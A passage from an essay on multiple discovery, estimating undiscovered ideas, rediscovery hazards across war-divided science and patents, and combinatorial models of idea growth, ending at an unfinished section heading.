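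In the same year Simonton ran six computer simulations that started from the same chance mechanism. He then added complications, including communication of successes and failures, exhaustion, and differences in the probability of success. The simulations produced the same distribution of multiples by number of finders, but they gave different numbers of *nulltons*, the ideas that nobody finds.

If a model with communication and a model without it can produce the same distribution, a good fit to the lists is little evidence for either. The problem is worse for estimating the number of nulltons, the ideas left to find. Better lists of famous multiples would not solve it, since even a perfect match to the number of doublets and triplets would not determine the number of nulltons.

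### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. They have two methods that make better use of the data than a single duplication rate.

The *Good–Turing* method, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. For ideas, suppose that a group of people have searched independently and that any one of them could have been the last. The last searcher contributed something new if nobody else found the same idea. The share of searchers whose ideas nobody else found is therefore a good estimate of the chance that one more searcher will find a new idea.

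The Good–Turing method can distinguish two cases that the coincidence probability can't. If a thousand searchers put half their effort into 100 favourites in a space of a million ideas, about 500 of them find an idea that nobody else finds, so the next searcher has about a 50% chance of finding something new. If the space has 400 equally likely ideas, only about 80 searchers find an idea that nobody else finds, and the chance is 8%. The method doesn't assume that ideas are equally easy to find. But it estimates the next searcher's chance of finding something new, not the number of ideas left. In the first case, that chance would still be about 50% if the space contained a billion ideas.

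*Capture–recapture* estimates the total size of a population. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. If 5 of the next 50 fish she catches have tags, her 100 tagged fish are probably about a tenth of the population, and the lake holds about 1,000. Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly used a method of this kind to estimate the population of France in 1802. The standard version assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If some fish are bolder than others, the biologist will keep catching the same bold ones and underestimate the population.

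### Product ideas from five classes

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied capture–recapture to 1,368 ideas from students in five classes on innovation and product development. About half the students were mid-career professionals, and each student typically submitted five ideas without seeing anyone else's. One class proposed new ventures that a team could prototype in six weeks, another proposed web-based products, two proposed physical products for college students that would sell for less than $50, and the last proposed classroom technologies.

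A set of 290 ideas contains 41,905 pairs, too many for anyone to compare one at a time, so Kornish and Ulrich gave each rater a list of about 75 ideas and asked for groups that were "identical or essentially identical". They counted two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them together. Even then, one idea could match a second, and the second a third, without the first matching the third. Under a looser rule of 50%, a chain of matching pairs connected a backpack with an umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. To avoid merging such ideas, they counted a group as one idea only if every pair in it matched.

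They then assumed that there are *T* possible ideas, all equally likely, so that the expected number of distinct ideas among *n* submissions is

*u* = *T* (1 − *e*^(−*n*/*T*))

This is the formula for *D* above with equal probabilities and a close approximation in place of the power. If 95 of the first 100 ideas are distinct, it gives a *T* of 966. Kornish and Ulrich also sorted the ideas into broader clusters, first by the specific need each idea met and then by general category, and estimated how many clusters there were at each level.

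| Class | Ideas submitted | Distinct ideas | Estimated total (95% interval) | Needs found, of estimated total | Categories found, of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 (1,205–3,704) | 110 of 158 | 69 of 82 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 (1,493–4,762) | 133 of 201 | 84 of 100 |
| Student products, 2008 | 290 | 271 | 2,115 (1,333–3,333) | 147 of 225 | 88 of 103 |
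| Student products, 2009 | 286 | 267 | 2,056 (1,299–3,226) | 147 of 228 | 98 of 112 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 (806–1,493) | 99 of 116 | 62 of 69 |

Repetition was rare even in the narrowest task, classroom technologies, where 87% of the ideas were distinct. How close the students were to running out of ideas depends on how finely we describe an idea. In classroom technologies, they had found about a quarter of the estimated distinct ideas, but 85% of the needs and 90% of the categories. Another hundred students would have produced many new ideas, nearly all of them in categories already found.

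The totals also depend on what the raters counted as identical. If we put the counts from the 50% rule into the same formula, the estimates fall to about 400 to 1,000, less than half of those in the table. Neither rule is obviously right (Kornish and Ulrich call both cut-offs arbitrary), and the 95% intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Kornish and Ulrich checked the assumption that all ideas are equally likely. When they instead used the frequencies they had observed, so that some ideas were as popular as the ones several students had submitted, the estimates rose by only 4% to 10%. They also used a simulation to test whether repetition looked too rare because students avoided repeating themselves, and found almost no effect.

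The check on frequencies offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the ideas nobody submitted are about as easy to find as the ones somebody did. In the example where a thousand searchers found about 600 distinct ideas in a space of a million, the equal-probability formula would put the total at about 890. Adjusting for the observed frequencies, roughly as Kornish and Ulrich did, would raise that to about 1,300, still less than a five-hundredth of the true number. The students' ideas may not have had such an extreme distribution, but a sample of a few hundred can't rule it out. I would treat Kornish and Ulrich's totals as a lower bound on how many ideas such students could eventually produce.

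The two classes that proposed student products had the same task in successive years and no students in common. Their search distributions were broadly similar, with about 5% of the ideas in each class concerning the bathroom and 10–15% concerning food and drink. Shared preferences like these lead searchers to the same ideas. But the first class proposed many products for cyclists and the second almost none, so an estimate based on the second class alone would have given little weight to a group of ideas that similar students had found a year earlier.

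Searchers' crowding onto the same ideas would matter less if the neglected ideas were worse. Students also rated one another's ideas on a ten-point scale, and ideas in larger clusters tended to receive slightly higher ratings. The relationship was positive and statistically significant in five of ten tests, and none of the ten significantly favoured rarer ideas. Even in the 2009 class, where the effect was strongest, each additional idea in a cluster was associated with a rating only about 0.06 points higher. The raters belonged to the same classes as the people who had the ideas, so they may have preferred ideas they would have had themselves. These ratings therefore don't show whether the ideas nobody found would have been worth less.

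### Ideas that nobody can have yet

Kornish and Ulrich define *T* as the number of ideas that an unlimited number of comparable people would produce. In their example, schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons asked for ideas for new surgical instruments would give different answers, and each group would have its own *T*. We could use a large sample of children's ideas to learn how many more ideas children have to offer, but not what surgeons would suggest.

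The same limit applies to a whole field. An idea that depends on an instrument nobody has built or a concept nobody has formed has a *pᵢ* of zero, so it adds nothing to the number of coincidences or distinct ideas, or to any estimate based on them. The data therefore can't show how many such ideas exist. When the missing instrument arrives, some of those zeros become positive, and the field may suddenly have far more ideas within reach than the old estimate allowed. A field whose researchers keep repeating one another may have exhausted what its present methods can find even though most of its possible ideas remain out of reach.

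## If one researcher misses a discovery, will another make it?

Duplication rates measure how often two people make the same discovery at almost the same time, but not whether someone else would eventually have made it if the discoverer had done something else. Clancy asks whether anyone would have found relativity if Albert Einstein had died in childhood, and how long it would have taken. Even if nobody else was working on a problem in the months around its solution, someone might have taken it up later and solved it.

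The *rediscovery hazard* is the yearly probability that someone else makes a discovery that its actual finder did not make or publish. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ

Clancy estimates *h* from the risk of being scooped. Suppose a project takes a year and carries his estimated 2–3% risk that a rival publishes first. If the researcher drops the project and the rivals carry on, the hazard *h* is 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes the idea in the next twenty years is then 54–67%.

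| Yearly hazard | Nobody finds it in 5 years | In 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |

Even if the chance that someone else will make a discovery is low in any given year, it adds up over a century. Merton could therefore be right that nearly every discovery would eventually be made, but losing one researcher could still leave a field without the use of an idea for a generation.

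### From scooping to rediscovery

The answer depends heavily on the length of time the 2–3% risk covers. Clancy points out that if a project takes two years and the risk is spread over both, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years rises to 74–82%. The protein data imply a lower chance, because Hill and Stein's 2.9% risk covers only the last few months of a project. If it covers four months, the risk is about 8.5% a year, and the chance that nobody solves the protein in twenty years is only 17%.

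But a hazard measured this way is probably too high for an idea that everyone has dropped. Researchers can be scooped only on problems they have chosen, and they often choose a problem because a new instrument or result has just made it attractive. Rivals who have seen the same instrument or result may choose it too, but a few years later they may have moved on.

The hazard could also rise. Clancy notes that a missed discovery may get easier as people fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely as science moves elsewhere. If the hazard starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years is about 30%, compared with 67% for a constant 2%. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance is 84%, and there is an 82% chance that nobody ever makes it.

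The hazard for some mathematical problems seems to have jumped suddenly. In 1987 Neil Immerman in the United States and Róbert Szelepcsényi in Czechoslovakia independently settled a question about computers with limited memory that had been open since the 1960s. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) calls it a mystery that a problem can stay open for decades and then be solved twice, independently, at almost the same time. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, only about one solved problem in thirty would have a second solver within a year. The computer scientist Ken Regan finds it less mysterious, since random events naturally bunch, as buses do. People also remember the pairs and forget the many old problems that only one person solved. Still, if a new technique brings an old problem within reach, we should expect several people to solve it soon afterwards, so the decades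 before the technique arrived are poor evidence of the hazard after it.

Clancy also simplifies by giving every idea the same hazard, or yearly chance of being discovered. Suppose instead that a tenth of ideas are popular and have a hazard of 16%, while the rest have a hazard of 1%. The average is 2.5%, the middle of his range. After twenty years, 74% of all ideas would still be undiscovered, compared with 60% if every idea had a hazard of 2.5%. That 74% combines 3% of the popular ideas and 82% of the others. So if ideas differ a lot, the typical idea is more likely to stay undiscovered than the average hazard suggests, and a popular one is much less likely to.

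### Science divided by war

Measuring the hazard directly would require hiding discoveries from people who could make them. The First World War came close to this. Allied scientists lost contact with those in the Central Powers, including Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

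In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how much the two camps' research diverged. They used an algorithm that treats two titles as similar if their words tend to appear in the same contexts, so a paper on "manifolds" can match one on "topology" even if their titles share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from the author's own country, from the rest of the author's camp and from the enemy camp. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from the author's own country. Similarity to papers by foreign allies did not fall significantly.

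The cause was probably ignorance of the other side's work. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, but citations to enemy research from before the war did not drop. If scientists had been refusing to credit the enemy, those citations would have dropped too. Leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, hardly changed either result.

The similarity between the two camps' titles would have fallen even if both were still making the same major discoveries, so the fall doesn't show that each camp missed most of what the other discovered. Two papers can have similar titles because one follows up the other, and the follow-ups stopped when the journals stopped arriving. The measure also averages over thousands of papers, nearly all of them minor, so a few shared breakthroughs would barely affect it. Iaria and colleagues caution that the divergence was not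 necessarily bad for science.

Another problem is that the most severe isolation lasted only about five years. Even if each camp had a 10% chance each year of making any given discovery it still lacked, it would have missed 59% of the other's discoveries in that time. We therefore can't use the war to distinguish ideas that would have taken a decade to reappear from ideas that would never have reappeared.

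The war does show that missing the other side's results hurt scientists' work in the meantime. Before 1914, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the most important research were to work from the future enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. More generally, scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work had still not regained their relative productivity by 1930. They should have recovered sooner if they could quickly have made the missing discoveries themselves, although they had also lost conferences and personal contacts.

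### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War kept two communities apart for much longer. In 1936 Soviet newspapers attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares what mathematicians in the two countries worked on in the 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics.

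Borjas and Doran attribute the divergence mainly to history. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did much less work in the areas they opened. John Milnor and Raoul Bott built a similar school in the United States around the topology of manifolds, and Soviet mathematicians never produced a comparable body of work. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet visitor. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

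American citations also suggest that some Soviet results had been missing from American research. The share of citations going to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990, and the share going to older Soviet papers rose 40% above its previous trend. Some of the increase may come from émigrés citing their own earlier work or their former colleagues' work.

But a field with few American papers could still contain an American version of its main theorem. Researchers on both sides did find several of the same major results. Leonid Kantorovich worked out the essentials of linear programming, a method for allocating scarce resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both found the basic theorem about which computing problems are hardest to solve, and published it in 1971 and 1973 respectively.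 Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, these examples can't show how common such matches were.

The separation was also incomplete. American societies and publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, although scientists often did not read the translations. Borjas and Doran describe how NASA announced in 1962 that it had used a satellite to discover a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet scientists had found the belt with rockets in 1959, and their results were already available in English. Once both countries could send instruments into space, the Americans needed only a few years to repeat the discovery.

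Borjas and Doran found no sign of a burst of progress in American mathematics after Soviet mathematicians arrived, though we might expect one if Americans had been missing many important results. Americans whose interests overlapped most with those of the émigrés published less than expected, and the émigrés' papers roughly made up the loss. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that Americans may have discovered them independently. Borjas and Doran think Americans did gain new ideas, but that competition for a limited number of jobs and journal pages cancelled the benefit. If they are right, we can't infer from total output how many Soviet ideas were new to Americans. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and count how many had an American counterpart.

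### Reinvention at the patent office

Patent examiners record later reinventions when they reject applications for inventions that already exist. In *Patents Used in Patent Office Rejections as Indicators of Value*, Cotropia and Schwartz (2025) study how often examiners use an existing patent to reject a later application. Clancy used their earlier (2018) data on 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14% of these patents in lack-of-novelty rejections of applications filed between 2008 and 2017.

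Many of those rejections did not end the application, because applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow their claims. To allow for this, Clancy used figures from the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. In their sample, 56% of applications were rejected for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% never became patents. Even if lack of novelty had caused all of those failures, it would have stopped only 57% of the applications that received such a rejection. Taking 57% of 14% gives 8%, which Clancy treats as an upper bound on the share of patents that someone reinvents over a decade. At that rate, about 0.8% a year, 85% of inventions would still have no second inventor after twenty years.

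The true share could be higher than 8%, though. Like the interference decisions, the rejections leave out inventors who found an existing patent and gave up. The 57% is a share of applications, so a patent that blocked several has a more than 57% chance of having caused at least one to fail. The data also start in 2008, so they miss anyone who reinvented a 1999 patent during its first eight years, when rivals may have been most active.

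Other errors inflate the figure. Some of the rejected applicants had read the earlier patent and failed to make their own version different enough. When the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%, so inventors' inability to look up earlier applications did not cause most of the overlap. The 2025 study also counts rejections for obviousness, and an invention can be an obvious step from an earlier one without being the same invention. Because there are errors in both directions, the 8% is at best a rough estimate of the hazard for ordinary patents.

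### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Some researchers hope to find things that nobody else would find soon. They would benefit from a list of discoveries whose author had no close rival, the opposite of Ogburn and Thomas's list. Such a list is hard to compile because potential rivals stop looking once they hear about a famous discovery.

People often suggest Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, as a discovery that nobody else was about to make. Shannon proved that every noisy channel, such as a telephone line, has a maximum rate, and that below this rate a sender can make errors as rare as desired. The nearest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about twenty years old. But Shannon credited Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan with independently developing formulas similar to his best-known one, which gives the maximum rate in the most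 common kind of noise. Only Shannon seems to have proved that such a rate is achievable with almost no errors. Other engineers soon learned of his proof, so nobody can say how long it would have taken someone else to find it.

Gregor Mendel's work is a better test because hardly anyone noticed it. He published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and nobody announced the same ratios until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns both did. A 34-year gap is unremarkable for an ordinary idea, since at a hazard of 2–3% a year, the chance of going that long without a second finder is between a third and a half. But if the hazard were constant, two people would be unlikely to then report the result within months of each other. Between 1866 and 1900, biologists had discovered chromosomes and watched them divide, which gave them new reasons to study inheritance.

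De Vries and Correns had each already read Mendel's paper when they published, and historians disagree about how much de Vries had worked out before reading it. Some also argue that Mendel was mainly asking whether hybrids could become new species, and that readers in 1900 found laws of heredity in his paper because they were looking for them.

One could object that Mendel's discovery changed little, since genetics began when other people reached his result and would probably have begun at about the same time without his experiments. The same objection applies to any finding that was ignored until someone repeated it. The long gap before the repetition shows that nobody else was close to the discovery, but also that nobody was using it.

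A discovery can be important even if nobody else is close to making it. If biologists had understood Mendel's work in 1866, genetics could have developed decades earlier. Évariste Galois died in 1832, leaving a theory of which equations have solutions in terms of roots. Nobody else found it in the fourteen years before Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and it then became a foundation of modern algebra. Niels Henrik Abel had worked on the same question and might have found the theory too, but he died in 1829.

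### Main lines and details

Clancy concludes that if one researcher missed a central piece of scientific or technical knowledge, another would probably find it, while less central knowledge could easily have developed differently. If the hazard for an important idea is 10% a year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is only 12%. He chose 10% as an illustration, but some evidence suggests that important work has a higher hazard, since promising problems draw more teams. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been anticipated, even after accounting for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that the patents examiners use to reject later applications tend to be more valuable on every measure they tried. In Hill and Stein's high-profile subsample, an 8.1% risk over four months would imply a hazard above 20% a year, although that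 subsample includes only races in which at least one team reached a leading journal.

Part of the contrast between trunk and twigs comes from how broadly we describe them, since a broad description fits more people's ideas than a detailed one. Even when other researchers are likely to find an idea that one misses, they may find it late. If the chance that someone finds it is 10% a year, the average wait is ten years.

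According to Clancy, the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Researchers compete when they can see a discovery's value in advance, as they did with the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine, which (Roughly) Daily (2025) lists as multiples. Few people had a comparable reason to study why a jellyfish glows. Osamu Shimomura studied it and described the jellyfish's green fluorescent protein in 1962. About thirty years later, biologists began using it to make chosen proteins visible inside living cells. If Shimomura had given up, they might have waited much longer for that tool.

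However, several researchers can make the same discovery even when it looks unimportant, if many people work with the same kind of material. Between 1987 and 1993, groups reading the DNA of a gut bacterium, a salt-loving microbe and the tuberculosis bacterium each found the same odd pattern of repeats. None of them was looking for it, and nobody yet knew that it would lead to the gene-editing method CRISPR. Reading DNA was becoming routine in many laboratories, so any of them could have found the repeats. Shimomura's discovery was much easier to miss because no laboratory routinely purified proteins from thousands of jellyfish.

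## How large is the space of ideas, and how much of it can be reached?

Nobody has counted the ideas in a real field, but a simple calculation suggests that there are far more than anyone could try. New ideas often combine old ones. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. With 50 components, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If an idea can use any number of components, each one is either included or left out, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, subsets. Ten million researchers testing one subset a day each would test about 0.03% of them in a century.

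If the researchers worked a thousand times as fast, they would cover about a third of the subsets in that century, but adding ten components would multiply the number of subsets by 1,024 and cancel the gain. Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 components have about as many subsets as there are atoms in the observable universe.

These totals depend on how many components an idea can combine. If no useful idea combined more than three of the 50, there would be only 20,875 candidates, and one researcher could test them all in 57 years. The totals also don't measure quality. Jones reports that when the economist Paul Romer presented calculations like these at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. How much the size of the space matters depends on how hard it is to tell the good combinations from the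 bad.

### When every test costs money

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that the ultimate limit on economic growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, because we will always have plenty of potential ideas. Clancy illustrates the argument with an economy that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, the economy gains 49 ideas. Combining these with each other and with the original 100 gives 6,076 new pairs, which yield another 61 ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for a few rounds and then explodes, with 1.6 million untried pairs in round five and 153 million in round six.

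Suppose each test costs $1 million. The entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for every test in round five more than ten times over, but only about a seventh of those in round six. From round six on, the number of ideas the economy gains depends on how many tests it can afford.

The algebra is short. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's model in a form that comes to this. Let *H* be the number of new combinations and *R* the amount spent on testing them, so that each combination gets *R*/*H*. The probability π that a combination becomes a useful idea is zero if nobody spends anything on it, and rises with spending at a steady or diminishing rate. The number of new useful ideas is

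*H* × π(*R*/*H*)

When *H* is huge, each combination gets very little money, and at such low levels π is nearly proportional to spending. So π is about *c* × *R*/*H*, where *c* is a constant. Multiplying by *H* gives the expected number of useful ideas, about *c* × *R*, which doesn't depend on *H*. In Clancy's example, a useful idea costs $100 million on average, so a budget of $1 billion buys about ten, whether there are a million combinations or a trillion.

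Weitzman assumes that the economy always spends the same share of its output on research. Research spending then grows with output, and output grows with ideas, so the economy settles into growth at a constant percentage rate. Tsur and Zemel let a forward-looking society choose the share, and find that it also settles on a constant one in the long run. This happens only if the return on investment is high enough to outweigh people's preference for consuming now and the economy starts with enough capital; otherwise, the economy stagnates.

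The result also requires that useful ideas don't become more expensive to find. Growth can stop if combinations get harder to make as their parts become more complicated, and it can accelerate without limit if they get easier. Weitzman described these cases but had no way to tell which one we are in.

His model leaves out duplication because it spreads the budget evenly over different combinations. But when the budget limits the search, duplication has the same effect as a budget cut. If a tenth of all tests repeat other people's tests, the economy gains a tenth fewer ideas, even though trillions of combinations remain untested.

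### When only the best idea counts

Ideas also differ in how useful they are. Jones treats each idea as a recipe whose productivity is an independent random draw from a fixed distribution, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have evaluated. If they have evaluated every recipe that *N* ingredients can form, the number evaluated is *K* = 2ᴺ.

Whatever the distribution, the chance that the next recipe beats the best of the first *K* is roughly 1/*K*, just as the chance that today is the hottest of *K* days is 1/*K* if the climate is stable. How much better the new record will be depends on the distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as we look for higher productivity. In an exponential distribution, the chance that a recipe has a productivity above *x* is *e*^(−θ*x*), where a larger θ means a thinner tail. Setting this chance equal to 1/*K* and solving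 for *x* gives the approximate productivity of the best recipe:

(log *K*) / θ = *N* × (log 2) / θ

Going from 50 ingredients to 100 multiplies the number of recipes by about 10¹⁵ but only doubles the productivity of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. The rapid growth in the number of recipes and the increasing rarity of good ones offset each other, so productivity grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

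| Distribution of productivity | The best of *K* recipes grows in line with | Growth of the best recipe if *K* = 2ᴺ and *N* grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (thinnest tail) | log(log *K*) | Linear, so the percentage rate falls towards zero |
| Normal | √(log *K*) | Exponential, at half the rate of *N* |
| Exponential | log *K* | Exponential, at the rate of *N* |
| Lognormal (thickest tail) | *e*^√(log *K*) | Faster than exponential |

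The same rapid growth in the number of possible recipes can therefore lead to slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on how good the best undiscovered recipes are. We can't learn how good they are by counting combinations.

Clancy points out that Jones's model also needs a nearly free way to sort recipes. Adding a 51st ingredient creates another 10¹⁵ recipes, and researchers in the model learn how good each one is. If every evaluation cost money, they would fall behind and progress would slow, because budgets grow exponentially at best and the number of recipes grows faster than that.

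Perhaps people can sort combinations with that little effort. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor", as if something had already screened them out. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl doubt that this can continue. In their model, researchers get worse at sorting as the number of possible combinations grows, and progress slows but never stops.

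Jones's evidence doesn't settle the matter. His model predicts that the number of valuable new ideas each year will rise, while an older model by Samuel Kortum, in which the tail is much thicker, predicts that it will stay constant. Jones notes that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased, but this doesn't show that anyone had rejected the alternatives with little effort.

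The draws are also unlikely to be independent. In real research, a recipe that works is a good clue to others that differ from it by one ingredient. This is one reason nobody has to examine all 10¹⁵ recipes, and one reason researchers who know about the same successful recipe will try similar things next.

### Ideas one step away

Many ideas are out of reach, however much effort researchers make, because one of their parts doesn't exist yet. Jones gives the example of the smartphone, which nobody could have invented before telephones, radio and semiconductors. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. When someone takes one of these steps, further steps become possible.

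In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) turned Kauffman's idea into a model with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an idea, a song or a word, and at first every ball has a different colour. At each step someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn, which represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

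When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after *n* draws grows roughly as

*n*^(ν/ρ)

With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the number of colours grows as the square root of *n*, so doubling it takes four times as many draws. Linguists call this pattern *Heaps' law*, in which new words appear more slowly as a text gets longer. When ν is larger than ρ, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate.

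In this model, new colours become rarer even though the urn contains more and more colours that nobody has drawn. With ν = 1, each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds two, so the number of undrawn colours grows by one. But every draw, new or not, also adds two more copies of a familiar colour, so familiar colours make up a growing share of the urn. A field in which new ideas appear more and more slowly may therefore have more unexplored possibilities than it had at the start, with its researchers spending most of their time on what they already know. Repeat draws aren't multiples, since whoever makes them can know about the first draw.

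The new possibilities affect the shape of the curve. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn that Fred Hoppe devised to study genetic mutation. New colours can appear in Hoppe's urn, but one novelty doesn't make another more likely. The number of colours grows only logarithmically, so each doubling of draws adds about the same number of new colours.

Tria and colleagues found Heaps' law in four sets of records: words in texts, tags on websites, edits to Wikipedia pages and songs that people played online. They also found that related items, such as songs by the same writer, came closer together in time than when the records were randomly shuffled, as we would expect if one novelty leads to the next. But most of these novelties were new only to the person concerned, such as a famous song that someone played for the first time, and were not discoveries in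 the scientific sense. Tria and colleagues only speculate that their findings extend to technology and science.

Heaps' law is also weak evidence for any particular mechanism. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) objects that an urn containing every colour from the start might account for the law just as well. Such an urn must eventually run out of new colours, but the available records may stop long before then. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, found that some systems behave like a single random process, while others, including natural language, look like several processes mixed together. Heaps' law alone doesn't reveal the difference, which appears only in the statistics of "avalanches" of novelties and repeats.

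### Combinations in American patents

Patents record more directly how inventors combine existing parts. The US patent office gives each patent one or more codes, out of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. One code, for example, covers the use of high-temperature superconductors in measuring and testing. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) found in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* that 77% of patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. The share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

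Until about 1870, codes, combinations of codes and patents all grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept appearing at the same rate, about six for every ten patents. The other four reused an existing combination. Inventors have therefore managed for well over a century with few new components, and they are still far from running out of combinations, since there are about 13 billion possible pairs of codes alone.

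If inventors chose from all these combinations at random, they would almost never repeat an earlier one, but four in ten did. A few codes and combinations account for a large share of the use. Age doesn't explain their popularity, since older codes were hardly more likely to be reused than newer ones. Youn and colleagues suggest that skills, professions and markets may keep inventors on established paths, that the technologies may fit together in only some ways, and that many combinations, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, would be pointless.

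Inventors also tend to combine closely related technologies. The patent office groups its codes into 474 classes, and about half of recent patents with several codes have all of them in one class. The share was also about half before 1930, but it fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single class.

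Two quite different devices can have the same codes, and the law allows patents on improvements, so a repeated combination of codes need not be a repeated invention. The 40% is therefore far too high as a duplication rate, though it does show that inventors concentrate on a small part of the space. The codes also depend on the patent office's decisions. In the early decades, inventors rushed to patent existing technologies, which inflated the growth in codes. The 60% may not be constant, either. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas in which the share of patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. On either figure, most inventions come from new combinations of familiar parts.

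### Finding the variables that matter

Researchers face the same explosion of possibilities when they try to explain something, since almost anything might affect the result. In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines early scientists asking what determines the speed of a sled. It could be the slope, the sled's weight, the weather, a curse, the phase of the moon or the feet of foxes running through the woods. There are billions of candidates, and each one doubles the number of combinations to test, so testing them blindly would never work.

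The scientists instead standardise the sled, the surface and the angle until they get the same speed every time. Suppose this takes a dozen variables, which together predict the speed to within 1%. The scientists have then learned much more than the speed of one artificial sled, because everything else in the universe can affect only the remaining 1%. The moon might still affect the speed by changing the surface of the snow, but anyone who has measured the surface can ignore the moon. Wentworth argues that science mostly advances by finding small sets of variables like these, through which all the others act.

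Twelve variables with two settings each have 4,096 combinations. A researcher who tested one combination a day could finish in about eleven years.

Wentworth acknowledges that researchers using this method may hold something constant without realising it. If every laboratory tests its sleds at normal air pressure, nobody will notice that pressure matters, and repeating the experiment elsewhere won't help. A reviewer of the essay objects that science can be useful without finding all the relevant variables. For example, medical researchers often just test whether one molecule improves a condition, although they know that many other things affect it.

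Knowing which variables matter also makes researchers more likely to try the same idea. If a thousand people each tried one of the 2⁵⁰ subsets at random, probably no two would choose the same one. If they all knew about the dozen variables and each tried one of the 4,096 combinations at random, we would expect about 122 matching pairs, but they would also be far more likely to find something. Much duplication may therefore be a side effect of the knowledge that makes a search feasible, and researchers could not eliminate it entirely without giving up some of that knowledge.

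Such convergence may even extend to very different minds. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that the world can usually be summarised in a few ways that leave out irrelevant detail, so many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstract concepts. If he is right, training researchers separately would not stop them from narrowing the search in similar ways. But people with the same concepts can still ask different questions. Soviet and American mathematicians, for example, shared most of their basic concepts but developed quite different areas of the subject.

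### Fourteen dimensions and a shared culture

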